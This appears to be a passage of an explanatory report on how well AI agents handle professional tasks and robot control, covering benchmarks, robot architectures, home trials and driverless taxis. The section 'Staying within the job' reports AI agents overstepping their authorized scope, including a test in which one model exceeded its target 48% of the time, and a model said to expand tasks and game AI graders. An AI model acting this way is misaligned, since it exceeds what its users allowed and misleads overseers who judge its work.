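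GDPx, which SemiAnalysis released on 2 November, found the same difficulty with newer models. Under30CEO reports that the best model scored 12% on assignments in eleven fields, with a default limit of eight hours each. In one assignment, the model joins a mock company takeover and must find facts in about 2,000 files. Nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. SemiAnalysis notes that safety filters lowered some models' scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, so the overall scores partly reflect what companies allow their models to do.

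Narrower jobs in law and finance are within reach. IBTimes UK reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in AA-AnalystAgent correctly on all five attempts. The questions are about real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's public health insurance programme spent on medical transport. If every question were equally hard, that result would require about 91% accuracy per attempt. OpenAI also says Astra passed more than twice as often as Fable 5.2 on a set of legal assignments where one serious factual error reduces the score to zero.

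### Research as paid work

Research is a demanding case because the client often can't specify the result in advance. In two case studies that Kirgis and colleagues published in July 2026, agents did the engineering for AI research papers, but the original researchers rejected what the agents produced. Like the café owner, these researchers knew what the work was for and had to accept or refuse all of it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) also concludes that it can't, based on early evidence from an Epoch test called InnovationEval. Two case studies are too few to give a success rate, but they fit METR's finding that models are weaker at tasks that need judgement.

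OpenAI's November figures on its own researchers' tasks are also evidence about paid work, because someone wanted the results of those tasks. Agents did worse on them than on METR's tasks, though Newsroom America reports disagreement about how to interpret the gap.

METR's November study of Anthropic seems to conflict with this evidence, because it claimed that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress there. But a speed-up measures what people and AI achieve together, so it doesn't require an agent to finish a whole job. If AI makes a share *s* of the work *a* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

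speed-up = 1 / [(1 − *s*) + *s*/*a*]

If AI makes part of the work ten times faster, that part needs to be only 56% of the total to double the overall pace. People could still do the rest and fix the agents' mistakes, as long as the calculation includes the time spent on fixes. The café's designer could produce twice as many menus with an agent's help, even if no client would accept the agent's menus without changes.

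Outsiders can't check how well METR's study supports the factor of two because parts of it are redacted. Research also needs computing power and time for experiments to run, and an agent that writes code faster doesn't reduce the need for either. Even a real doubling would not mean that AI had reached OpenAI's "innovator" or "organization" level in the sense of working without people.

### Staying within the job

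A professional also respects the limits of the assignment. A designer with access to the café's email may use it to find the new price of decaf, but not to renegotiate with the supplier. The designers, the owner and the printer look only at the finished menu, so none of them would detect that she had renegotiated. A tester therefore has to examine the agent's actions as well as its finished work.

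In 2026, AI agents exceeded their authorization in several incidents, and OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope.

OpenAI had reported better results for the previous version, GPT-6 Astra. It tested whether models would go beyond their assigned target when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-6 Astra never did, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when run without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI designed and ran this test itself, and the trouble with GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that good behaviour in one version may not carry over to the next.

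OpenAI promotes GPT-6.2 Astra for complex professional work. However, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator thezvi says the model solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted. He says it commonly expands tasks beyond what was requested and is very good at producing work that AI graders rate highly. His view rests on users' reports and his own judgement rather than a controlled test. If he is right, an AI grader would overrate the model, as the Center for AI Safety's automated judge overrated GPT-5.5.

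## Embodiment: what it means and how a model controls a robot

An agent that designs a menu can take a minute to compute its next action because the file doesn't change in the meantime. In a kitchen, milk can boil over while the software computes. Brewing the coffee, the last stage of the errand, therefore requires embodiment as well as a correct plan, because the software has to keep adjusting a body's movements to its sensor readings in real time.

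The controlling software has to cope with four conditions. The first is that its view of the surroundings is incomplete and contains errors. A robot's hand may hide the cup it is reaching for, and the robot's own position is uncertain. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026) describes 31 episodes in which a language model steered a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. After each step, the model received a report of the movement it had requested, which sometimes differed from the movement the robot had made. When the robot turned too little, the model could continue on the wrong heading.

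The software also has to respond in time. A cup that slides off a 90 cm worktop hits the floor in about 0.43 seconds, so a correct response that takes a second comes too late.

Contact forces are the third condition. A robot's hand must grip a cup hard enough to lift it without crushing it, and the cup's weight shifts the robot's balance. These forces are hard to predict. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* reports that a robot from Fauna Robotics could walk on almost every surface but tripped on a carpet with extremely high friction.

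Lastly, many physical actions are irreversible. A programmer can often restore a deleted file from a backup, but nobody can unbreak a cup.

### Five test cases

An agent in a simulated house has no physical body, but it meets some of these conditions. *Evaluation of Habitat Robotics using Large Language Models* (2025) uses Meta's PARTNR benchmark, which tests how language models plan and coordinate robots' work in simulated indoor scenes. The agent's actions affect what it sees next, as they would in a real house. But the simulator only approximates friction and contact, and a tester can pause it while the model computes or restart it after an accident.

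A language model that describes a camera image has sensor data but controls nothing, because its description doesn't affect the next image. If it also chose where to point the camera and used each new image to make the next choice, it would control a very simple body.

A robot arm that repeats a fixed program has a body and exerts real forces, but it doesn't use sensor data to guide its movements. If someone moves the cup it is programmed to pick up by 5 cm, the gripper closes on empty air and the program continues. Epoch AI counts a robot as autonomous only if it perceives its surroundings, makes decisions and acts without human control, which excludes the large majority of industrial robots in use.

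A person remotely controls a teleoperated humanoid. According to The Straits Times' *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can’t multitask*, a person off to the side was steering Neo, a home robot that the company 1X launched in October 2025. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) concludes that people also controlled the Tesla robots that served drinks at an event in October 2024. Such a demonstration shows that the hardware can make a bartender's movements, but not that software can direct them. A person and software can also share control. For example, software may keep the robot upright while a person moves its hands.

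A driverless car meets the definition of embodiment, although it doesn't look like a person and need not contain a language model. It senses the road imperfectly, has to react within a fraction of a second, depends on the grip of its tyres and cannot undo a crash. Its job is still narrower than a household robot's, because a car mainly has to avoid touching things. Scientific American adds that homes and construction sites vary far more than highways, so success on the road is weak evidence that a robot could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

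### Choosing among ready-made skills

Engineers mainly connect language models to robots either by having the model choose among skills that other software carries out or by training a model to output the movements itself. There are also levels of control in between. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) gave language models several kinds of control over robots, from direct motor commands to more abstract instructions.

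Google researchers tried the skill-based design in SayCan, introduced in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022). Their robot had a set of trained skills, each with a short text description. The language model estimated how likely each description was to be a useful next step, and a value function estimated the chance that the skill would work in the robot's current situation. The software multiplied the two numbers and ran the skill with the highest product.

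Say the host has spilled coffee on the table. With made-up numbers, the calculation might look like this:

| Skill | Useful next step | Chance of success now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a rag | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Go to the sink | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Pick up a placemat | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.08 |

The rag is the most useful object, but the robot can't reach it from the table, so it goes to the sink. There the chance of picking up the rag might rise to 0.80, which would give that skill the highest product, 0.48. The language model contributes general knowledge, such as that a placemat makes a poor rag. The value function keeps the robot from choosing steps that sound sensible but are impossible at that moment.

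SayCan's results improved when the researchers used a better language model on the same robot. But a language model can't make up for a skill that doesn't work. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, explains that generating the movements was the bigger obstacle for many tasks.

*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu et al., 2026) returned to the skill-based design with a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. The team, from Stanford and Caltech, had Astra direct a Unitree G1, a humanoid about 1.3 m tall, in a kitchen from which the system had no training data. The robot first explored the room, recording it with cameras and a laser scanner while Astra chose where to look. Astra then used the recordings to build a digital twin, a simulated 3D copy of the kitchen. The system links each stored image to the place where the robot took it, so if Astra recognises a drawer in an image,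 the navigation software can find the way back to it.

Astra could call five skills: navigate, pick, place, open a drawer and pick from a drawer. It used them through tool calls, much as the shopping agent calls `place_order`. 雷峰网's *GPT-6 丝滑「上身」宇树 G1，斯坦福把机器人控制链封装成了一套「专属 API」*, an article from a Chinese technology news site, describes what a call contains. To pick something up, Astra gives a point in the current camera image and says which hand to use. Software on a nearby laptop does the rest:

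1. It outlines the object around that point and measures the object's distance with a pair of cameras.
2. It computes a grip and plans a path for the arm, checking for collisions along the whole path as well as at the end.
3. As the arm moves, it tracks the object in new images and corrects the arm's aim.
4. If the fingers close without touching anything, it tries a different grip or moves the robot. After a limited number of tries it reports the failure to Astra, which can change the plan.

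The arm and hand receive commands 250 times a second, and the whole-body controller updates 50 times a second. Astra runs on remote computers and takes seconds to make a decision, so the robot stands still between skills but keeps its balance.

Huh and colleagues demonstrated two tasks. In one, the robot gathered coffee bags on the kitchen island and threw away spoiled milk and juice cartons. In the other, a person asked for some forgotten medicine without saying where it was. The robot used its stored images to find the right drawer, opened it, handed over the medicine and threw away a carton. The system had not been trained in this kitchen, but the robot had mapped the room before the tasks began.

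These demonstrations establish a capability but don't measure its reliability. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* points out that the team has shown only two tasks in a single laboratory kitchen, and that part of the footage runs at 14 times real speed. The motors in the fingers also overheat during long use. Astra can combine the five skills in its library in new ways, but it can't do tasks that require other skills, such as wiping the table.

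A recent simulation test gives success rates for a similar arrangement. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, describes results that the testing company Artificial Analysis published on 25 November 2026. Nine language models wrote code to direct a simulated G1, while a separate controller kept it balanced. All nine got full marks for navigating a warehouse. None got any laundry into a washing machine, and they placed five dishes in the rack in 90 dishwasher trials. When the robot got a box onto a shelf, it did so by squeezing the box between its palms, without using its fingers. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of 100 attempts. HomeBody's engineers supplied a finished grasping skill, which may be why their robot could pick up cartons while these models struggled with dishes.

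The software between the model and the robot also makes a large difference, as the harness did on ARC-AGI-3. In an experiment by the non-profit Robocurve, Astra had to stand three bottles upright using real robotic arms. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. Robocurve then let it adjust the speed and send several commands without waiting for a new model response each time. With these changes, the same model succeeded in all 10 attempts and took a median of 4 minutes, though 10 attempts is a small sample.

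### Producing the movements directly

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Williams calls Google's RT-2, from 2023, the first such model. Google's researchers took a language model that could process images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations to output the position and rotation of the gripper at the end of a robot's arm.

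A language model outputs tokens, so *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) turned movements into tokens. It divided the range of each part of a movement, such as forward motion or rotation, into 256 numbered steps. If the gripper can move between 10 cm back and 10 cm forward, each step covers about 0.8 mm, and a movement of 3 cm forward becomes step 166. The model outputs one number for each direction, each rotation and the opening of the gripper, and software converts the numbers back into a movement. The model learns from demonstrations the same way it learns from text, by predicting the next token. This let RT-2 apply some of what the original model had learned from the web to objects in front of the robot.

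However, the model was slow. Its largest and most capable version had 55 billion parameters, ran on four AI chips outside the robot and produced only one to three commands a second.

*π0* (2024) describes a model that converts patches of the camera images into lists of numbers of the same kind that it uses for words. The numbers for the word "filter" in an instruction and those for the paper filter in the picture can then influence each other in the computation. A part of the network called the action expert uses the result to produce an action chunk, a short sequence of commands for the robot's joints.

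The action expert uses a technique called flow matching. During training, software mixes a recorded movement with random numbers, and the network learns which way to change the mixture to recover the movement. When the robot is running, the network starts from random numbers alone and improves them in small steps:

new value = old value + step size × predicted direction

Suppose the random starting value for one joint is −2° and the right movement is 8°. The network should predict a direction of +10°. With a step size of 0.1, each step adds 1°, so ten steps move the value from −2° to 8°. The real network does this for every joint and every moment in the chunk together, and it predicts the direction again at each step.

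Predicting 8° directly can fail because demonstrations often disagree. If half the demonstrators reach around a jug on the left and half on the right, a network that learns the average will steer the hand into the jug. With flow matching, some random starting values lead to the left path and others to the right. Discrete tokens can also represent both paths, but using them means rounding each movement to the nearest step and generating the tokens one after another.

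Chunks partly make up for a large model's slowness. If a chunk holds 50 commands and the robot carries out 50 a second, the model needs to run only about once a second. But the robot spends that second acting on an old image. If the host slides the cup aside, the hand goes to where the cup used to be. Shorter chunks let the robot react sooner but require a faster model.

### One control cycle in Helix 02

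Helix 02, from the US robotics company Figure, deals with this conflict by dividing the work among three networks that run at different speeds. *Introducing Helix 02* gives "Carry the bowls to the counter" as an example instruction.

The slowest network, System 2, takes the scene and the instruction as input and produces a list of numbers that represents the immediate goal. Figure publishes no update rate for this network, but *Figure Helix*, a secondary summary, gives 7 to 9 updates a second for the equivalent network in the 2025 version.

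System 1 runs 200 times a second. Its inputs are the goal, images from cameras in the head and palms, readings from fingertip touch sensors, and joint positions. It outputs a target for every joint, from the legs to the individual fingers.

System 0 runs 1,000 times a second. It receives targets from System 1, along with the state of the joints and the motion of the body, and sends the motors five commands for each target.

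Suppose a bowl starts to slip as the robot walks. The fingertip sensors, which can detect a force of three grams, register the change. System 1 can set new targets for the fingers and arm at its next update, at most 5 milliseconds later. System 0 moves the joints towards those targets and adjusts the legs as the weight shifts. System 2 doesn't need to act, because the goal is still to carry the bowls to the counter. In the 0.43 seconds a cup takes to fall from a worktop, System 1 produces about 86 sets of targets and System 0 about 430 commands, while the largest RT-2 model would have produced one command, or possibly two.

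Figure filmed Helix 02 unloading and reloading a dishwasher in a full-sized kitchen. The task took four minutes and 61 actions, and Figure says no one intervened. At the published rates, four minutes comes to 48,000 sets of joint targets and 240,000 motor commands. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that Figure didn't give an error rate or say how many attempts the film took. The dishes were plastic, it adds, and it's unclear how the robot would perform in a kitchen with a different layout.

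### Is a specialised movement model still necessary?

A general language model can also specify movements itself, and Astra has done this better than roboticists expected. Researchers at Nvidia had it control a simulated robot on a benchmark called RoboLab-120, with no training on robot data. unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026), a report from a Hong Kong technology site, gives these results:

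| Model | Success rate | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Astra in a continuing session of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | 74.8% | About $36.40 per successful task |
| Astra, "Direct Policy" version | 66.3% | About 18.6 seconds per inference; $1.96 per successful task |
| Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, a specialised robot model | 36.8% | Milliseconds per inference |
| π0.5, a successor to π0 | 28.0% | Milliseconds per inference |

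The best specialised model on the benchmark's leaderboard had scored 51.0%, but Nvidia did not run that model in the same test. The delay matters more than the exact lead, because a real cup keeps falling while the model computes, whereas a simulated one can be paused. During one 18.6-second computation by Astra, Helix 02's System 1 would update the joint targets about 3,700 times.

Astra's average also depends on the choice of tasks. On RoboDojo, another simulated benchmark, it briefly ranked first. Understanding Robots found that it excelled at tasks such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but had trouble with precise ones such as inserting tubes into a rack. The best specialised models had the opposite strengths, so a couple more precision tasks might have put a different model first. Results with real robot arms were similarly uneven. Berliner Zeitung reports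 that Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but succeeded at a harder task in only 2 of 20.

Researchers disagree about whether large general models will replace specialised ones in robots. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that a single large model could handle both the reasoning and the movements. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubts that Astra will take over robotics, because it is slow to react to sudden changes and too large to run on board a robot. Guanya Shi of Carnegie Mellon University argues that robots will still need small specialised models that work without a network connection. OpenAI has partly sided with general models by dissolving its separate robotics team and moving the researchers into its main research group.

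The dispute is mostly about speed and size, which could improve. It matters less for designs such as HomeBody, where faster software handles the movements, so Astra can be slow.

### Where the training data comes from

Developers of language models can train on text that people wrote for other reasons. Robot developers have no comparable store of recorded movements, and recording new ones takes as long as performing them. Xinrui Bi of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot told The Straits Times that robots can't yet run on their own at scale "because there is not enough data". Car makers have an advantage in collecting data. Tesla, for example, gets training data from the cars its customers drive, while few households own a humanoid robot.

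Teleoperation gives the most directly useful data. A person steers the robot through a task while software records the camera images, joint positions and commands, so the data comes from the same body and sensors the model will use. But an hour of an operator's time yields at most an hour of data from one robot, and a recording made with a two-fingered gripper may not suit a robot with a five-fingered hand.

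Filming people is cheaper because it doesn't require a robot. OODA Loop's *The Robot in Your Kitchen* describes workers in headsets moving around a mock kitchen in Silicon Valley, one of whom picks up a bottle of hot sauce while keeping her hands in view of the camera. Other companies film home cooks and workers in an Indian textile workshop. But video of a hand closing around an egg doesn't show how hard the fingers press, and a human hand doesn't look or bend like a robot's.

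*HuGe* (2026) tries to fill some of these gaps with more than 2,000 hours of first-person human and robot recordings. Its developers played the human movements back on a simulated robot to estimate the missing joint readings, and redrew the arms in some videos to look more like a robot's. Adding the altered videos to robot demonstrations significantly improved a real G1's success at picking up and dropping objects. Figure also claims that its newer Helix 2.5 benefited greatly from data on human behaviour, according to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*.

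Simulation can produce far more experience than either method. Figure trained System 0 entirely in simulation, using over 1,000 hours of recorded human motion as examples of how to move. More than 200,000 simulated environments ran in parallel. Even at real-time speed, they would give the network about 23 years of practice every hour. Figure varied the simulated conditions widely so that the network would not depend on details the simulator gets wrong. *Simulation and Human Mocap* describes a similar approach to whole-body control and notes that much of the motion data already exists because film and game studios recorded it.

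The recipe suits walking and dancing better than housework. According to Understanding AI, training a robot to handle objects is much harder than training it to dance, and a simulator must model friction and soft materials accurately before a robot can use it to learn to fold a towel. Still, in March 2026 Ai2, a US research institute, announced robot models that learned entirely in simulation and then worked on real robots without further training. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* describes a small language model that learned to write robot-control code from rewards in simulation. Its success rate at stacking cubes rose from 4% to 44% in simulation and reached 76% on a real arm. The higher score on the real arm suggests the two tests were not equally difficult.

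A robot can also learn by practising the task itself. The developers reward successful attempts, as in DeepSeek's training on mathematics problems, but someone or something has to judge each result and put the cup back. If an attempt and the reset together take two minutes, one robot working without breaks can make 720 attempts a day, and the practice wears out its motors.

General language models can benefit somewhat from much less practice. Williams describes how Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, connected Astra to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. By the fifth attempt, the picture was strikingly good. In the Artificial Analysis test, each model had five practice runs per task and could save instructions for later. Saved instructions help only with problems that the model can solve by changing its instructions, and all nine models still left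 the laundry outside the machine after practice.

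## How far robots have got outside the laboratory

A video can show that a robot is able to do a task, but measuring its reliability requires counting its failures. The available counts range from a regulator's monthly figures on driverless taxis to a reporter's notes on a cleaning robot that couldn't manage the stairs.

### Driverless taxis

Waymo, which began as Google's driverless car project, carries passengers in cars without a driver. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses the state regulator's data to report that these cars completed 1,528,823 rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day. It was Waymo's busiest month in the state so far.

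Waymo doesn't publish its exact fleet sizes. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, reproduces Bloomberg's estimates for the 13 US metropolitan areas where Waymo was operating at the start of September. They range from a few dozen cars in Denver to more than 1,200 in San Francisco, and total at least 3,600. San Francisco and Los Angeles together have more than 2,100, so Waymo's cars in California averaged at most about 24 rides a day each.

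The cars take passengers only within fixed areas, which cover about 860 km² in San Francisco and 130 km² in Dallas. Waymo maps each area in detail before it opens the service, so rides there aren't zero-shot. The areas are growing quickly. In late October, Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles (about 650 km²) across five of them within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

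In the best-known safety study, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the company's crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimated rates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or death, and 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian.

Empty cars may explain part of the first result. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, while a human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could be injured. But this can't explain why Waymo's cars injured fewer pedestrians. The study is also too small to compare deaths, because at the US rate of roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, 56.7 million miles would produce fewer than one.

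A fleet also fails differently from a population of drivers because every car runs the same software. In December 2025 Waymo issued a software recall after its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. A software fault like this can endanger children wherever the fleet meets a school bus, rather than only at the stop one human driver passes, but a single update can also correct every car.

Waymo's cars also get help from people. When a car's software cannot determine how to proceed, for example at a blocked lane, it can send a query to remote staff, who answer it or suggest a path. The car still steers and brakes itself, so this isn't teleoperation, but the service depends on the staff's help. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights. Waymo said that its software treats such junctions as four-way stops but sometimes requests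 confirmation from staff, and that the power cut had caused a spike in requests and delayed the answers.

Suppose a company runs 3,600 driverless cars, and each needs human help for 30 seconds once an hour. Thirty people could provide it if the requests were evenly spaced. If a power cut makes every car need help once every five minutes, the company needs 360 people. Cars that need little human help on average may therefore still depend on it heavily when many of them meet the same problem at once.

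### Factory robots

Factories use far more robots than taxi companies do, but most of those robots need much less intelligence. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* cites figures from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, that put the number of industrial robots in operation worldwide in 2025 at five million, 9% more than a year earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year. Most industrial robots repeat fixed movements in places that engineers have arranged for them, so the total is only weak evidence that AI can handle unfamiliar surroundings, though it is strong evidence that robots can do useful physical work.

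BMW's trial of Figure 02, an earlier humanoid from the company behind Helix, came closer to testing the newer kind of AI. Over ten months in 2025, the robot picked up sheet-metal parts at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, and positioned them for welding. It moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 operating hours and helped produce more than 30,000 cars.

That is an average of 72 parts an hour, or one every 50 seconds, and about three parts per car. The totals are evidence of sustained paid work, but they don't include the share of parts that the robot placed correctly or how often people had to step in. For the trial, BMW also added safety barriers and partitions and improved the plant's 5G coverage, changes that people can't be expected to make at home.

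### A general model for robot arms

While the robot at BMW had one job, π0.7 is a single model for many jobs and several types of robot. Physical Intelligence, which developed π0, released it in April 2026. Ai, Amin and colleagues explain in *π0.7* that the model has about 5 billion parameters and, like π0, produces movements in chunks. The main changes are in the training data and the instructions that accompany that data.

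Robot developers usually discard clumsy demonstrations, because a model that learns from good and bad examples alike may average them. Ai and colleagues kept many of them, including failures, and labelled them with the recording's length, its quality from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake in a given part. When the robot is working, its prompt specifies quality 5, no mistakes, and a pace close to that of the fastest 15% of recordings.

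To test the labels, they trained eight models to fold laundry, one with labels and one without on each of four sets of human demonstrations: the best 30%, the best 50%, the best 80% and all of them. The models with labels kept improving as the data grew, even though its average quality fell, while adding the poorer demonstrations could make a model without labels worse.

The prompt can also contain a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later, such as a fridge door open with the gripper on its handle. A separate image-generating model produces the picture from the robot's current view and the next instruction. The picture can show details that words leave out, such as where to hold the handle.

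π0.7's training data also includes videos of people, material from the web, and attempts by earlier models. Physical Intelligence had used reinforcement learning to train some of those models for a single task. π0.7 matched these specialised models at making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes. The espresso result does not count as passing the coffee test, because the training data included espresso-making.

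The shirt-folding result is a better test of transfer. Physical Intelligence had collected its folding data mostly on small, light robots with two arms, and none of it on the UR5e, a larger and heavier industrial arm. π0.7 folded shirts with a pair of UR5e arms in 80% of attempts. Ten teleoperators, who averaged 375 hours of practice at steering robots but had also never folded shirts with those arms, succeeded in 80.6% of theirs. On a measure with partial credit, the teleoperators scored 90.9% and π0.7 scored 85.6%.

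The people in this comparison were using awkward equipment for the first time. They would probably fold a shirt far more reliably by hand, and they might soon have improved with the UR5e. But the result suggests that a company can collect demonstrations on a cheap robot and use them on an expensive one.

### The air fryer and the question of reuse

Physical Intelligence also asked π0.7 to put a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. The company's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), reports that with only the general instruction, the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps: take hold of the handle, open the fryer, pick up the sweet potato, put it in and close the fryer.

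The researchers then used the spoken instructions from several such sessions to train a new part of the system that chooses the next step. The robot then did the task without a coach about as well as it had with one. Nobody had to steer its arms through a new demonstration, so a person who can describe a task could teach it to the robot without learning to operate the robot.

The company regards this as an early sign that a robot can combine skills in new ways, much as a language model can translate a sentence into French and put the result in a computer format. A sceptic could reply that such a large training set probably contained all the pieces. The company searched the data and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer in a home, as well as some from a public dataset that used a different arm. Ai and colleagues concede that the breadth of their data makes it hard to measure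 how new a test instruction is.

These recordings weaken the claim that the robot had never encountered the task. They can't account for everything the robot did in the test, because they look quite different from it and closing a fryer is only one of the steps.

Another experiment gives better evidence that π0.7 does not simply reuse what it saw in training. The training data showed robots moving food from a fridge to a microwave, and the researchers asked π0.7 to do the reverse. A robot that only repeated what it had seen would have put the food in the microwave. π0.7 could follow the new instruction, but only with the generated pictures. The individual movements, such as opening a door and putting down a plate, may still all have been familiar.

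π0.7 also folded shirts differently from the people who gave the demonstrations. They had tilted the small robot's gripper to press the cloth against the table, whereas π0.7 brought the UR5e's gripper straight down, which suits the larger arm. It may have learned that grip from other tasks on the UR5e, so this too could be a new combination of familiar skills.

The evidence therefore favours recombination over plain copying, but it doesn't show that π0.7 can produce a kind of movement that wasn't in its training data. Recombination may be enough for household work. π0.7 also pressed the plunger of a French press, although nobody had collected robot data for that task. Without a coach, it couldn't complete a long, unfamiliar task from a single general instruction, and the coffee test requires that ability.

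### Thirty unfamiliar homes

In September 2026 Figure tested a humanoid robot in 30 unfamiliar homes it had rented in the San Francisco Bay Area. The robot ran Helix 2.5, the successor to Helix 02, and its tasks were to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. Adcock (2026), the company's chief executive, posted four hours of film with a link to Figure's report. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 reports in *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026) that the robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%.

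Figure's rules, which Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026) sets out, were strict:

- **Living room:** The robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, with at most one minute per toy.
- **Towels:** The four corners of each folded towel had to lie within about an inch of one another, with at most three minutes per towel.
- **Bed:** The pillows and both corners of the duvet had to reach the top third of the bed, with the duvet smooth. The limit was one minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet.

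Figure gave no partial credit and counted a trial as a failure if a person intervened for safety. It fixed the scoring rules in advance, used the same version of the model for each chore in every home, and had the results judged blind.

The homes, toys, towels and bedding were new to the robot, but 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* stresses that Figure had trained it on all three chores in other places. The trial therefore tested whether the robot could do familiar chores in unfamiliar homes, which is easier than working out how to use an unfamiliar coffee machine.

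If the 420 trials were independent, chance would make the 56% figure uncertain by about five percentage points either way. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because there were on average 14 trials per home and one cramped bedroom could cause several to fail. Gulf News notes that the figures come from the company and that no independent reviewers had checked them.

A householder who asks the robot to do all three chores would see a success rate lower than 56%. If each chore has an independent 56% chance of success, the chance of finishing all three is 0.56³, or about 18%, and raising it to 90% would require a success rate of about 97% on each chore. If failures tend to occur in the same difficult homes, the chance of finishing all three is higher than 18%, but it can't exceed 56%.

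Figure pretrained Helix 2.5 on Index, the company's collection of recordings of human behaviour, before teaching it the chores. Леви reports in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* that more than 86,000 people a week contribute, using a phone app and wearable cameras, and that the collection grows by about 35 minutes of video every second. That rate is equivalent to 2,100 people recording at once.

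To measure the effect of Index, Figure trained another model with the same design on the same chores, but without pretraining. It succeeded in only 9% of trials. Леви gives 8.3%, but the difference is too small to affect the conclusion. No single test chore made up more than 1.9% of Index, so the gain probably didn't come from Index having many examples of any one test chore.

The comparison is less informative about whether human behaviour is the best material for pretraining, because the weaker model started from random numbers, whereas Helix 02 had started from a model already trained on images and text. A fairer comparison would have given both the same starting point. Figure also compared Helix 2.5 with a version of Helix 02 that had been trained in the place where Figure tested it. Helix 2.5 was tested in unfamiliar homes and had half as much task training, but it matched that version's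 success rate.

Figure also trained four models on increasing amounts of Index data, up to eight times the smallest amount, and used the smaller models to predict the error of the largest. The prediction was very accurate, but the error is the difference between predicted and recorded movements. Figure has not shown that reliability at chores will improve as predictably, and it says it has not solved general humanoid robotics.

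### Tests that more than one company can take

Figure and Physical Intelligence each chose their own tasks, so their success rates can't show which model is better. Pranav Atreya and colleagues introduced RoboArena in 2025 to allow such comparisons. Testers at seven academic institutions used the same type of robot arm but chose their own tasks and surroundings. Each tester ran two models on the same task without knowing which was which, and recorded which did better. The first round compared seven models in more than 600 paired trials.

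Letting the testers choose makes it harder for developers to train for the test. But RoboArena mainly ranks models against each other, so the best one may still fail most of its tasks. Some RoboArena researchers also work for Physical Intelligence, whose models were among those tested, although the blind comparisons limit any bias. Figure's result remains unchecked because RoboArena uses a single arm and Helix 2.5 controls a humanoid.

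The BEHAVIOR challenge, run by researchers at Stanford, tests longer chores in simulation. Its first edition, in late 2025, had 50 household tasks and supplied 10,000 demonstrations for training. The winning entry scored 26%, even with partial credit. Part of the gap between this and Figure's 56% comes from the tasks, since many of BEHAVIOR's take several minutes and involve more than one room. The entries are also older than π0.7 and Helix 2.5, so the score doesn't reliably show what the newest models can do. It still suggests that a robot's success on three chores may not carry over to fifty.

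The roboticist Benjie Holson, an outsider, had proposed the events in Physical Intelligence's "Robot Olympics" of December 2025, so the company couldn't simply pick tasks its robots were good at. The events include getting through a self-closing door, making a peanut butter sandwich and washing a greasy pan. Physical Intelligence trained its earlier model, π0.6, on the individual tasks, ran the attempts itself and succeeded in about half of them. In later tests by Ai and colleagues, which gave partial credit, π0.7 came close to the specialised versions at the sandwich, the door and turning a shirt inside out, without separate training for each task.

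In simulated trials by Artificial Analysis in November, language models wrote code for a robot, and none got any laundry into a washing machine. The trials don't measure specialised models such as Helix 2.5. No test has yet compared the leading humanoids in the same unfamiliar homes.

### The people behind home robots

Customers can already order 1X's household humanoid, NEO, which the company advertises for $20,000 or $499 a month. Market Business News reports that the order page lists US deliveries from 2026, with subscriptions to follow, and deliveries to other countries from 2027. The publication treats these as plans, not as evidence that many households have the robot. NEO will arrive with basic autonomy, and owners can schedule a remote expert to supervise it in more complicated tasks.

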